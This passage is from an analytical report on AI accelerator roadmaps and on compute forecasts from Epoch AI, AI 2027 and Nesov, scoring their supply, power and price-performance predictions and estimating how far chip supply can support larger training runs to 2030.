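AMD said in January 2026 that its MI500 series would arrive in 2027, made on a 2-nanometre process and using HBM4E. Rubin Ultra uses the same memory, which is reportedly scarce. Amazon has promised that Trainium4 will have at least three times Trainium3's 8-bit speed and four times its memory bandwidth, but it gave no date when it announced the chip in December 2025. Google usually announces a TPU only months before customers can rent it, so it has no comparable public roadmap. Outsiders must rely on supply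 chain reports for its plans beyond the TPU 8t and 8i, such as the reported goal of up to 15 million chips by 2028.

### Why companies publish them

Customers need time to plan buildings, power and cooling for a new rack, and a roadmap encourages them to plan for one company's products. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that Amazon's cloud division would install 2 million more of its GPUs by about July 2028. That averages 250,000 a quarter, or about 13% of what Nvidia probably sold in the October quarter. Some of them could be models that Nvidia has not yet finished designing.

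Suppliers use roadmaps to decide what capacity to build. Huang has said that suppliers can take Nvidia's commitments "to the bank", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results*. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Colette Kress, interim chief executive in November 2026, told investors that Nvidia had supply agreements through the end of the decade. She also said Nvidia might pay suppliers in advance to help them expand.

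Roadmaps are partly self-fulfilling. If Nvidia promises a chip for 2028 and pays for the memory production lines it needs, the chip is more likely to arrive that year. Money is less effective against engineering problems. In January, all three HBM makers reportedly had to redesign their products after Nvidia asked for faster memory, and Rubin still shipped with less bandwidth than Nvidia had promised that month.

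Shares in suppliers fell sharply in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong after the report that Kyber would be delayed. According to The Decoder, analysts saw this mostly as profit-taking. Even so, a chip company has good reason not to announce a delay before it must. Nvidia responded to the report by saying its roadmap was intact, and in November called it "on track". Neither statement names a product or a date, so nobody can later show that it was wrong.

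A company can also lose sales by promising too much too early, because customers may wait for the next chip. That risk is small during a shortage. Kress said in May 2026 that the price of renting an H100 had risen 20% since the start of the year, although Rubin was only months away.

### What a forecaster can use

Nvidia has kept its main chip generations in the order it announced. Rubin followed Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra and Feynman have been planned as the next releases since March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. Special-purpose chips such as CPX are much less certain.

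The memory capacity announced for a company's next chip is usually reliable, because designers settle the number of memory stacks early. Rubin shipped with the 288 gigabytes that Nvidia had promised about 18 months earlier, but AMD cut the MI325X's capacity by 11% within four months of announcing the chip. During the current shortage, forecasters should give less weight to capacities promised for 2027 and later.

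Roadmap dates are less reliable when a product depends on a new package or rack. Blackwell introduced a two-die package and a 72-GPU rack, and both caused delays. Rubin kept the two-die layout and used an updated version of the same rack, partly to make production easier, and it arrived on time. Rubin Ultra was supposed to combine a four-die package with a new rack, and both have reportedly run into trouble. Three generations are too few to give a reliable average delay, but they suggest using the promised date for a chip in a familiar system and allowing six months to a year more for a chip in a new system. Feynman and AMD's Helios both carry the higher risk of delay, Feynman because it uses stacked dies and Helios because it is AMD's first rack of this kind.

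A delay to a new chip reduces total computing power by less than the chip's specifications suggest, because customers can buy the older model instead. If GB300s had replaced Rubins in the October quarter, Nvidia would still have sold about three-quarters as many H100-equivalents.

Speedup claims for whole systems deserve the most scepticism. In March 2025 Nvidia said a Rubin rack would be 3.3 times as fast as a GB300 rack. That ratio matches Rubin's sparse 4-bit rate divided by the GB300's dense rate. Using dense rates for both gives a ratio of 2.3. AMD has promised a thousandfold gain from the MI300X to the MI500, but its projection compares a full rack of the new chips with an older server platform.

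Nvidia now advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for a Rubin rack as for a GB200 rack. Based on unofficial power figures, a Rubin GPU has only 1.8 to 2.3 times the GB200's dense 4-bit speed per watt, and bandwidth per watt has risen even less. Better software, faster links and a workload chosen to suit the new rack could account for some of the remaining gain. Nvidia's own MLPerf Endpoints results suggest that such gains are possible in some conditions.

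Nvidia cut Rubin's bandwidth but kept the tenfold claim, and has not said whether it recalculated it. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* notes that the performance figures Nvidia presented in August came from the company and its customers. Until independent tests cover more workloads, a forecaster can start from the change in peak speed and bandwidth and treat the tenfold figure as an upper limit.

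## How hardware forecasts are made and how they have scored

Nvidia's and AMD's public roadmaps end in 2028 at the latest. Forecasters who need to look further ahead mostly extend a past trend, model the features that make a chip fast, or estimate the supply of each input that chips need.

### Extending a trend

A trend forecast needs only a starting value and a growth rate. In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which starts from the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The largest training runs had been growing about 4.1-fold a year, so six more years would give:

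3.8 × 10²⁵ × 4.1⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ operations

At that rate, the largest run would have passed 10²⁶ operations in about March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass that level. Grok 4 followed in mid-2025 with about three times as many operations as the trend line gave for that date. It is still the largest known run, and the trend line passed it around the middle of 2026. Companies may have completed larger runs since then without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate their size.

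A forecast that extends a past trend depends on which GPUs the forecaster includes. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years across all of them, every 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs, and every 2.07 years for those that machine learning researchers typically used. Over a decade, these rates give gains of 16-fold, 10-fold and 28-fold.

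A trend can also change for reasons that past data do not show. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger clusters take longer to plan and build. It estimates one to three years for a gigawatt data centre, and four to five for Meta's Hyperion. Colossus 2, which came close to a gigawatt within 16 months, shows that a determined company can beat such estimates.

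### Modelling the chip

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 report by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, tries to explain why GPUs get faster. They started with 21 features of 1,948 GPUs and kept two, the number of cores and the process size, which is the number of nanometres in the name of the manufacturing process. Adding more features barely improved the fit. The formula predicts 32-bit speed:

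log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size)

Doubling the cores raises the predicted speed by 89%, and halving the process size raises it by 32%. Nvidia's Rubin is a good test because it came out five years after the data end. It has 28,672 cores and uses a 3-nanometre process:

10.07 + 4.09 − 0.19 = 13.97, or about 94 trillion operations per second

Nvidia lists 130 trillion, so the formula is 28% too low.

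Hobbhahn and Besiroglu forecast future chips by extending the historical trends in transistor size and number of cores until each reached a limit. They assumed that transistors would stop shrinking somewhere between about 3 and 0.7 nanometres, the lower of which is close to the size of a silicon atom. After that, designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors per core, down to a minimum based on past GPUs. In 1,000 simulated projections, the median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Projected performance levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second.

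Rubin is already inside that range, but it has two large dies, and the model assumes that GPUs stay about the same size. Each Rubin die performs 65 trillion 32-bit operations per second, slightly fewer than the H100's single die did in 2022. Nvidia has put its effort into low-precision tensor cores, which the model leaves out, so the lack of progress per die does not show that transistors have reached a physical limit. At 4 bits, Rubin's peak is 35 times the top of the predicted range, so even an accurate forecast of 32-bit speed would be of little use for AI.

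Process size has also become a poor measure of progress. If process names were real lengths, going from 5 to 3 nanometres would fit 2.8 times as many transistors into the same area. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, in which a forecaster checks earlier claims about hardware, puts the actual gain from TSMC's 3-nanometre processes at about 35%. Much of the shortfall came from on-chip memory, which hardly shrank.

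### From packaging wafers to 100 million H100s

Epoch AI's 2024 report went beyond the trend line and asked whether the world could supply a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Its estimate for chips has four parts:

1. **Packaging and memory.** TSMC's CoWoS capacity was 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023, and analysts expected 33,000 to 35,000 by the end of 2024. TSMC planned to add 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts for HBM were for growth of 45% to 60%. Epoch AI assumed that the number of AI chips made would grow by 30% to 100% a year.
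2. **Logic.** TSMC was making about 180,000 wafers a month on its 5- and 3-nanometre processes. One wafer gave about 28 working H100 dies, so 2 million H100s needed only 71,000 wafers, or about 5% of a year's 5-nanometre output. Epoch AI concluded that wafers were unlikely to be the limit.
3. **Speed.** Each new chip would be faster, by 44% a year.
4. **One company's share.** The company with the most chips would own about a third of the world's stock and use 80% of it for training. That makes 26% available for one run, with a range of 16% to 40%.

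Epoch AI's full model draws each input from a range of values, but a much simpler calculation comes close to its results. The simpler calculation, shown below, starts with production of 3 million H100-equivalents in 2024 (about 2 million H100s plus other chips) and adds up everything made through 2029.

| Growth in chips made | Growth in computing power made | Total made, 2024–2029 | Share for one run | Available for one run |
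|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 1.9-fold | 145 million | 16% | 23 million |
| 60% a year | 2.3-fold | 342 million | 26% | 89 million |
| 100% a year | 2.9-fold | 909 million | 40% | 364 million |

Epoch AI's published median is 100 million H100-equivalents, with an 80% confidence interval of 20 to 400 million. These are the chips one company could use for a single run, so the median implies nearly 400 million worldwide. Running 100 million for a little over four months at 40% utilisation gives the report's median of 9 × 10²⁹ operations:

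100 million chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 11 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁹

The interval for the size of the run is 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰.

### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

The power estimate starts from the 27 megawatts that Llama 3.1 405B's 16,000 H100s needed. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is about 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it would need:

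- Chips would become 28% more energy-efficient each year, or about four times as efficient by 2030.
- Developers would train with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which doubles the operations per watt.
- Runs would get 20% longer each year, so that by 2030 they would last three times as long and spread their energy use over more time.

Together these changes cut the power by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:

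27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 gigawatts. To see whether one company could get that much, it projected that US data centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90 in 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If one training run could use 26% of that, it would have about 8 gigawatts, only a third more than it needs.

The 30 gigawatts left for AI is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small changes in either have a big effect on it. If total capacity grew by 20% a year instead of 15%, AI would get about 60 gigawatts.

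Epoch AI made similar estimates for training data and for latency:

| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030 (operations, 80% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

On a logarithmic scale, 2 × 10²⁹ is in the middle of the range for power but near the bottom of the range for chips. Epoch AI therefore concluded that a run of this size was likely feasible and that power would run out first. It also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated. The US added a net 250 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010.

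### The 2030 forecast after two years

Nobody can score the main conclusion until 2030, but data already exist for many of the inputs. The table compares the 2024 assumptions with later estimates, most of which appeared in earlier sections.

| Quantity | Epoch AI's 2024 report | Later estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2024 | 33,000–35,000 | 35,000–40,000 | Slightly low |
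| Growth in chips made, compared with CoWoS capacity | 30–100% a year | About 87% in 2025, 29–86% in 2026 | Within range |
| Growth in computing power made | 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Within range |
| Growth in advanced logic wafers | 5–20% a year | About 30% a year to 2025 | Too low |
| Logic as a limit | Unlikely | N3 scarce in 2026 | Missed |
| Growth in AI data centre power | 47% a year (US) | About 100% a year | Too low |

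The forecast for computing power did well. Its range of 1.9- to 2.9-fold growth comes from multiplying Epoch AI's figures for growth in chip numbers and for the annual gain in chip speed, which is 44%. Sales have grown at a rate slightly above the middle of that range.

The forecast for logic wafers was the clearest miss. Epoch AI was right about 2025, when its own later estimate put the four largest designers' share of advanced logic at about 12%, and wafer supply grew faster than it had assumed. But it had treated the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre (N3) processes as one pool, and N3 made up only about 50,000 of the 180,000 wafers a month. When the main accelerator families all moved to N3 in 2026, spare capacity on the older process was of little help. Epoch AI had called it plausible that AI chips would come to dominate TSMC's newest processes, as Apple did in 2023 when it took around 90%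 of N3 output, but left this out of its main estimate.

The power forecast was too cautious. Growth of 47% a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 would give US AI data centres 9.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The sites Epoch AI has located worldwide already have 20.4 gigawatts. If 72% of that is in the US, matching the US share of computing power sold since 2022, the US has about 15 gigawatts at those sites alone. Epoch AI had deliberately assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected, but developers who installed their own gas turbines did not have to wait for the utilities.

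The claim that power would be the first constraint has a mixed record so far. Power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chips were probably the tighter constraint in 2026. The order could change again before 2030.

Later work by some of the same researchers also lowered one of the other limits. The 2024 report modelled latency but not data movement, which it noted in a footnote might matter sooner. Three months later, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled both. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives their limit for efficient three-month runs as 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of the size the earlier report called feasible.

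### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much hardware would exist by then. He expected packaging and memory capacity to double each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gave annual growth of about 1.65-fold in chip production. Multiplying this by a 1.35-fold annual gain in chip efficiency gives about 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's computing power.

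| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | About 20 million |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 52 million |
| AI data centre power, 2026 | 29 GW | About 44 GW (26–68) |
| AI data centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | Roughly $630–680 billion |
| Rubin's 16-bit speed | 6 petaFLOPS | 4 petaFLOPS |

The estimate of 52 million assumes the stock grew 2.6-fold during 2026, as it did in the year to mid-2026. The power estimate is the earlier one based on known sites, and its range reflects uncertainty about the share of computing power Epoch AI has located. The spending estimate adds Nvidia's expected data centre revenue for its fiscal 2027 to Broadcom's AI revenue, then scales up the total using Epoch AI's finding that servers and networking make up about 68% of a data centre's capital cost. It leaves out AMD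 and the server makers' margins, so true spending was probably higher.

Dean's forecast, made for a scenario that many readers considered extreme, therefore underestimated hardware growth, though not by much for a quantity that changes so fast.

Dean made the same mistake as Epoch AI about the supply of logic wafers. He called wafers "very unlikely" to limit production over the next three years because he expected AI chips to need at most about 40% of TSMC's combined 5- and 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. SemiAnalysis now expects AI to use 86% of the 3-nanometre capacity that year. Dean and Epoch AI both relied on the combined total, so their agreement was weak evidence.

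The leading company's share of the hardware is harder to check. Dean put it at 9% of the world's stock in late 2025, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had under 4 million at the end of that year. Anthropic probably had over a million and OpenAI significantly more, so OpenAI's total could match Dean's figure or be much higher.

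Dean's forecast for training runs looks less accurate. He expected a run of 10²⁷ operations to finish by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026. The largest known run, Grok 4, used half as many operations as he forecast for May 2025. Either developers kept larger runs secret or they used more of their new chips for other work, such as serving customers and running experiments.

### Price-performance in older AI timelines

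Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, known as AI timelines, often assume that computing gets cheaper at a steady rate. In Epoch AI's older GPU data, computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 1.74-fold in two years. The table tests this by comparing the H100 at its estimated 2023 price of $30,700 with the GB300 at $43,000 in 2025.

| Precision | H100 (TFLOP/s per $1,000) | GB300 (TFLOP/s per $1,000) | Ratio |
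|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 16-bit | 32 | 58 | 1.8 |
| 8-bit | 64 | 116 | 1.8 |
| Fastest available (8-bit and 4-bit) | 64 | 349 | 5.4 |

The forecast was almost exactly right at 16 and 8 bits. Performance per dollar fell at 32 bits, the precision Epoch AI used to measure the trend. The forecast was far too low for developers who can switch to 4 bits.

Some timelines also include a limit on total improvement. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which the price of computing levels off after falling about a millionfold. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, that would take 50 years, or 34 years at the 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Six years at these rates gives only a 5- to 11-fold gain, so the limit remains untested.

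Hobbhahn and Besiroglu give a limit of 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar. This appears to be an error, because that is how many operations a whole GPU at their predicted performance limit would perform in three years. If the GPU cost $10,000, the limit would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

Spending has contributed more than price-performance to the growth in training compute. Training compute has grown fourfold a year, and on a logarithmic scale, a 32% annual gain in performance per dollar accounts for about a fifth of that growth. Spending on training runs, which grew about 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI, accounts for about two-thirds. A timeline that forecast prices perfectly but assumed flat budgets would have missed most of the increase in compute.

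### Revenue beat forecasts by more than chips did

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue help predict hardware purchases because revenue pays for chips. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

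That revenue was about 70% above the scenario's figure, while the world's stock of computing power was only about 30% above Dean's. Dean's forecast for compute spending was closer still, at $40 billion for the leading company in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of just under $40 billion. OpenAI may have spent more than Anthropic, however.

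One possible reason is that customers can increase their AI spending within months, while a chip factory takes years to build. Chip output over the next year or two would then be easier to forecast than revenue, because it depends largely on existing factories and contracts. One scenario is too little evidence to establish this, and revenue forecasts can also be too high. Todd predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 and thinks he may have overshot.

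Todd explains that his early forecasts of AI abilities were too low because he often chose a rate halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024. For hardware, giving more weight to the older data would make a forecast too high, because growth in computing power sold has slowed since 2023.

### Revised baselines, changing units and borrowed estimates

Forecasters disagree even about the starting stock. Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated that the world had 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024, while Dean estimated 4 million. Dean's forecast of 40 million for the end of 2026 is a tenfold increase from his baseline but a 16-fold increase from the middle of Epoch AI's range. A forecaster can therefore get the total right and the growth rate wrong, or the reverse.

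Forecasters also revise their inputs. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that training runs will get only 10% to 20% longer each year, because developers do not want to wait for a model while methods improve. If runs lengthen by 10% a year, the factor of 24 in the earlier power estimate falls to about 14, and the run needs 9.5 gigawatts instead of 6. A later paper that Epoch AI wrote with EPRI, a US electricity research institute, gives 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs in 2030. Anyone scoring Epoch AI in 2030 will have to choose which of these estimates to use.

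The choice of unit also affects how a forecast scores. Dean's forecast for Rubin was 50% too high at 16 bits but too low by total processing performance, the bit-weighted measure from US export law that he used to define the H100-equivalent. By that measure, Rubin is worth 8.8 H100s, not the six he expected. A GB300 is worth 3.8 H100s by the same measure but 2.5 by Epoch AI's 8-bit measure. In Dean's unit, the world's stock therefore exceeded his forecast by more than the table shows.

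A developer's total also depends on how a user is defined. OpenAI's models also run on computers that Microsoft pays for, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that its treatment of such arrangements may change a developer's total by 10% to 25%.

Most of the "actual" figures are themselves estimates. TSMC has never published its CoWoS capacity, so the score for the end of 2024 compares an early outside estimate with a later one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* draws its totals for the leading developers from power disclosures, financial filings, other analysts' work and its own data centre research. If the same analysts inform both a forecast and the figure used to check it, an error common to both will go unnoticed.

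Forecasters also borrow from one another. Dean used Epoch AI's rate of chip improvement and its estimates of how many chips each company owned. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's. Similar numbers from these three sources would therefore be much weaker evidence than similar numbers from three independent ones.

Public forecasting questions could avoid some of these problems by fixing the definition and the date in advance, but the range of possible answers has to allow for growth in capacity. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) opened in September 2025 with a range of 15 to 200 million. Epoch AI's estimates put world capacity above the bottom of that range before the end of the year.

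## What chip supply implies for AI scaling

AI developers have been increasing the size of their training runs faster than chipmakers have been increasing supply. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both trends continue, the largest run's share of new computing power doubles every year (5 ÷ 2.5 = 2). A run that needs a tenth of a quarter's chips would need all of them in a little over three years:

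log 10 ÷ log 2 ≈ 3.3 years

Actual training runs start from a smaller share of chip supply. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which about 160,000 H100s could perform in three months at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. That is about 4% of a quarter's sales in late 2025. No known run since Grok 4 has been larger, so there is little recent evidence that the fivefold trend has continued.

The table shows how the 3.3 years changes when one assumption changes at a time.

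| Change | Years until one run needs everything available |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 |
| Training compute grows fourfold or sixfold a year | 4.9 or 2.6 |
| The run starts at 4% of sales, like Grok 4 | 4.6 |
| Developers switch once from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers | 4.3 |
| Runs get 1.4 times longer every year | 6.5 |
| Developers can use all existing chips, not just new ones | 5.6 |
| One company can get at most 40% of new chips | 2.0 |

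### Ways to stretch the supply

Longer training runs do the most to slow growth in the number of chips needed, but only temporarily. Runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year, so the number of H100-equivalents in the largest run has needed to grow only 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029).

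Lower precision gives a one-time gain. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers makes up for one year of the gap, and switching to 4 bits on newer chips could make up for another year.

A leading developer can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's grew threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and their combined share grows by a third each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's.

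Within a company, training competes with other uses for compute. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a 2026 post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, estimates that inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half or more by 2026. Developers would prefer to stop that share from rising further, because they need better models to stay competitive. They also use a lot of compute for experiments, and could give up some of those experiments to make the final training run larger. In 2025 Epoch AI expected such shifts to sustain fivefold growth in training compute for another one to two years.

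### The case for continued growth to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030, as long as companies keep investing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also considers continued growth technically feasible, but notes that feasibility does not show that developers will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Both rely on Epoch AI's 2024 report, so they add little independent evidence about chips.

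Companies have since shown they are willing to spend. If the trend continues, capital spending by the largest cloud companies will reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

However, "current rates" can imply very different amounts of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives possible increases in training compute by 2030 of 125-fold in one place and 3,000-fold in another, which correspond to three and five years of fivefold annual growth. Epoch AI's 2024 report considered a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 400 times the training compute of Grok 4. Reaching that by the end of 2030 would take only threefold annual growth from mid-2025. Fivefold annual growth over the same period would lead to a run of about 3.5 × 10³⁰ operations.

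The next table compares the two runs, assuming each lasts three months and uses 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. It starts from the earlier estimate of 52 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026. In the slower case, sales grow 1.7-fold a year after 2027.

| | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | 3.5 × 10³⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents needed | 32 million | 570 million |
| Share of world stock in 2030 if it grows 2.6-fold a year (2.4 billion) | 1% | 24% |
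| Share of world stock in 2030 if sales slow (0.9 billion) | 4% | 62% |

Epoch AI estimated in a 2024 report that one company could use 26% of the world's chips for a single run. The smaller run would need far less than that, so it would be possible even if growth in chip supply slowed considerably. Fivefold growth until the end of 2030 would be possible only if supply kept growing at its recent rate and one company devoted an enormous share of the world's chips to a single model.

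### The case for a slowdown

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, bases the case for a slowdown on cost. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) makes the following argument:

1. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026.
2. Chips became only about 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, so the cost of the largest system also had to rise, by about 2.35-fold a year.
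3. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first borderline plausible and the second unlikely unless AI has become a huge commercial success.
4. Once spending stops growing, computing power grows only 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

Epoch AI's newer figure for price-performance growth, 1.49-fold a year, would shorten those 22 years to 19. One commenter on the post expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown, with chip production rising 30% and hardware improving 20% each year. Weaker demand would also force chip designers to accept lower profits, which would make chips cheaper.

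*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) gives year-by-year estimates. They assume three-month runs with 8-bit numbers and are based on guesses about how much of a leading company's power goes to one run. The last column shows fivefold growth from the same starting point.

| Model year | Power for the run | Operations, Nesov | Operations, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
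| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 6.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10³⁰ |

Nesov's estimates grow about fourfold a year until 2029 and 1.7-fold a year after that. They still reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2031, only about a year after the date in Epoch AI's report.

Chip manufacturing gives another reason to expect a slowdown. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* divides the roughly threefold annual growth in leading developers' compute into three factors:

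1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (AI's rising share of advanced wafers) ≈ 3

AI's share of wafers cannot keep rising for long, since SemiAnalysis already expects it to reach 86% of N3 in 2027. Better chips and new factories alone would give growth of about 1.7-fold a year. This assumes that new factories contribute 1.2-fold a year, which may be too low, because TSMC's N3 revenue doubled in the year to September 2026, partly because TSMC converted older lines.

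Epoch AI's 2025 article on lead times adds a financial argument. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather fund a smaller step, see whether it earns money, and then decide on the next. Larger steps also take longer to build:

| Investment by one developer | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented GPUs | Almost none |
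| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

In an article, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. Developers can shorten these delays by starting permits early or paying for work in advance. The predicted slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. The article assumed that OpenAI's computing stock would grow 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms, but Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

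Nesov and Epoch AI therefore disagree more about how long spending can keep growing than about what factories can make. Cloud companies have increased capital spending by about 70% a year. With price-performance improving 49% a year, the computing power that spending buys grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49), the same as the recent growth in computing power sold. If spending kept growing at that rate from $770 billion in 2026, it would reach $6.4 trillion in 2030, more than 5% of today's world economic output. Spending that much would probably require AI to have already raised economic growth a great deal.

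### From compute to length of task

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute would affect what AI can do. It measures AI capability by time horizon, a metric developed by the evaluation organisation METR. An AI agent has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a human professional an hour. The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

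Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at steady rates. Under these assumptions, the two growth rates are proportional on a logarithmic scale:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

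OpenAI's research compute had grown at almost the same rate as the time horizon, about 3.3-fold a year. If growth in compute fell to 2.5-fold a year, the time horizon would double every nine months instead of seven. At 1.7-fold it would double every 16 months, and at Nesov's figure of 1.4-fold, about every two years.

To test the formula, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, developers used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The formula predicts a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers used the compute. Ten times as much compute was associated with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

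The evidence covers only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The gains also levelled off somewhat in the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If it had to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the delay would be seven years instead of four. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown starts. If the levelling off is real, delays would be longer, and a one-week time horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

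Nesov compares models instead of tasks. Allowing for a shortage of training text, Nesov guesses that the 2028 model might have 20 times the effective compute of the 2026 model. That improvement would be about as large as the one from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Mythos 5. The next improvement, from 2028 to 2031, would be about a third smaller.

### Can better algorithms make up for scarce chips?

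Developers also get more from each chip by improving their algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates this gain at two- to sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, a threefold gain would increase effective compute 15-fold a year. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold, maintaining that rate would require a sixfold gain from algorithms, the top of the estimated range.

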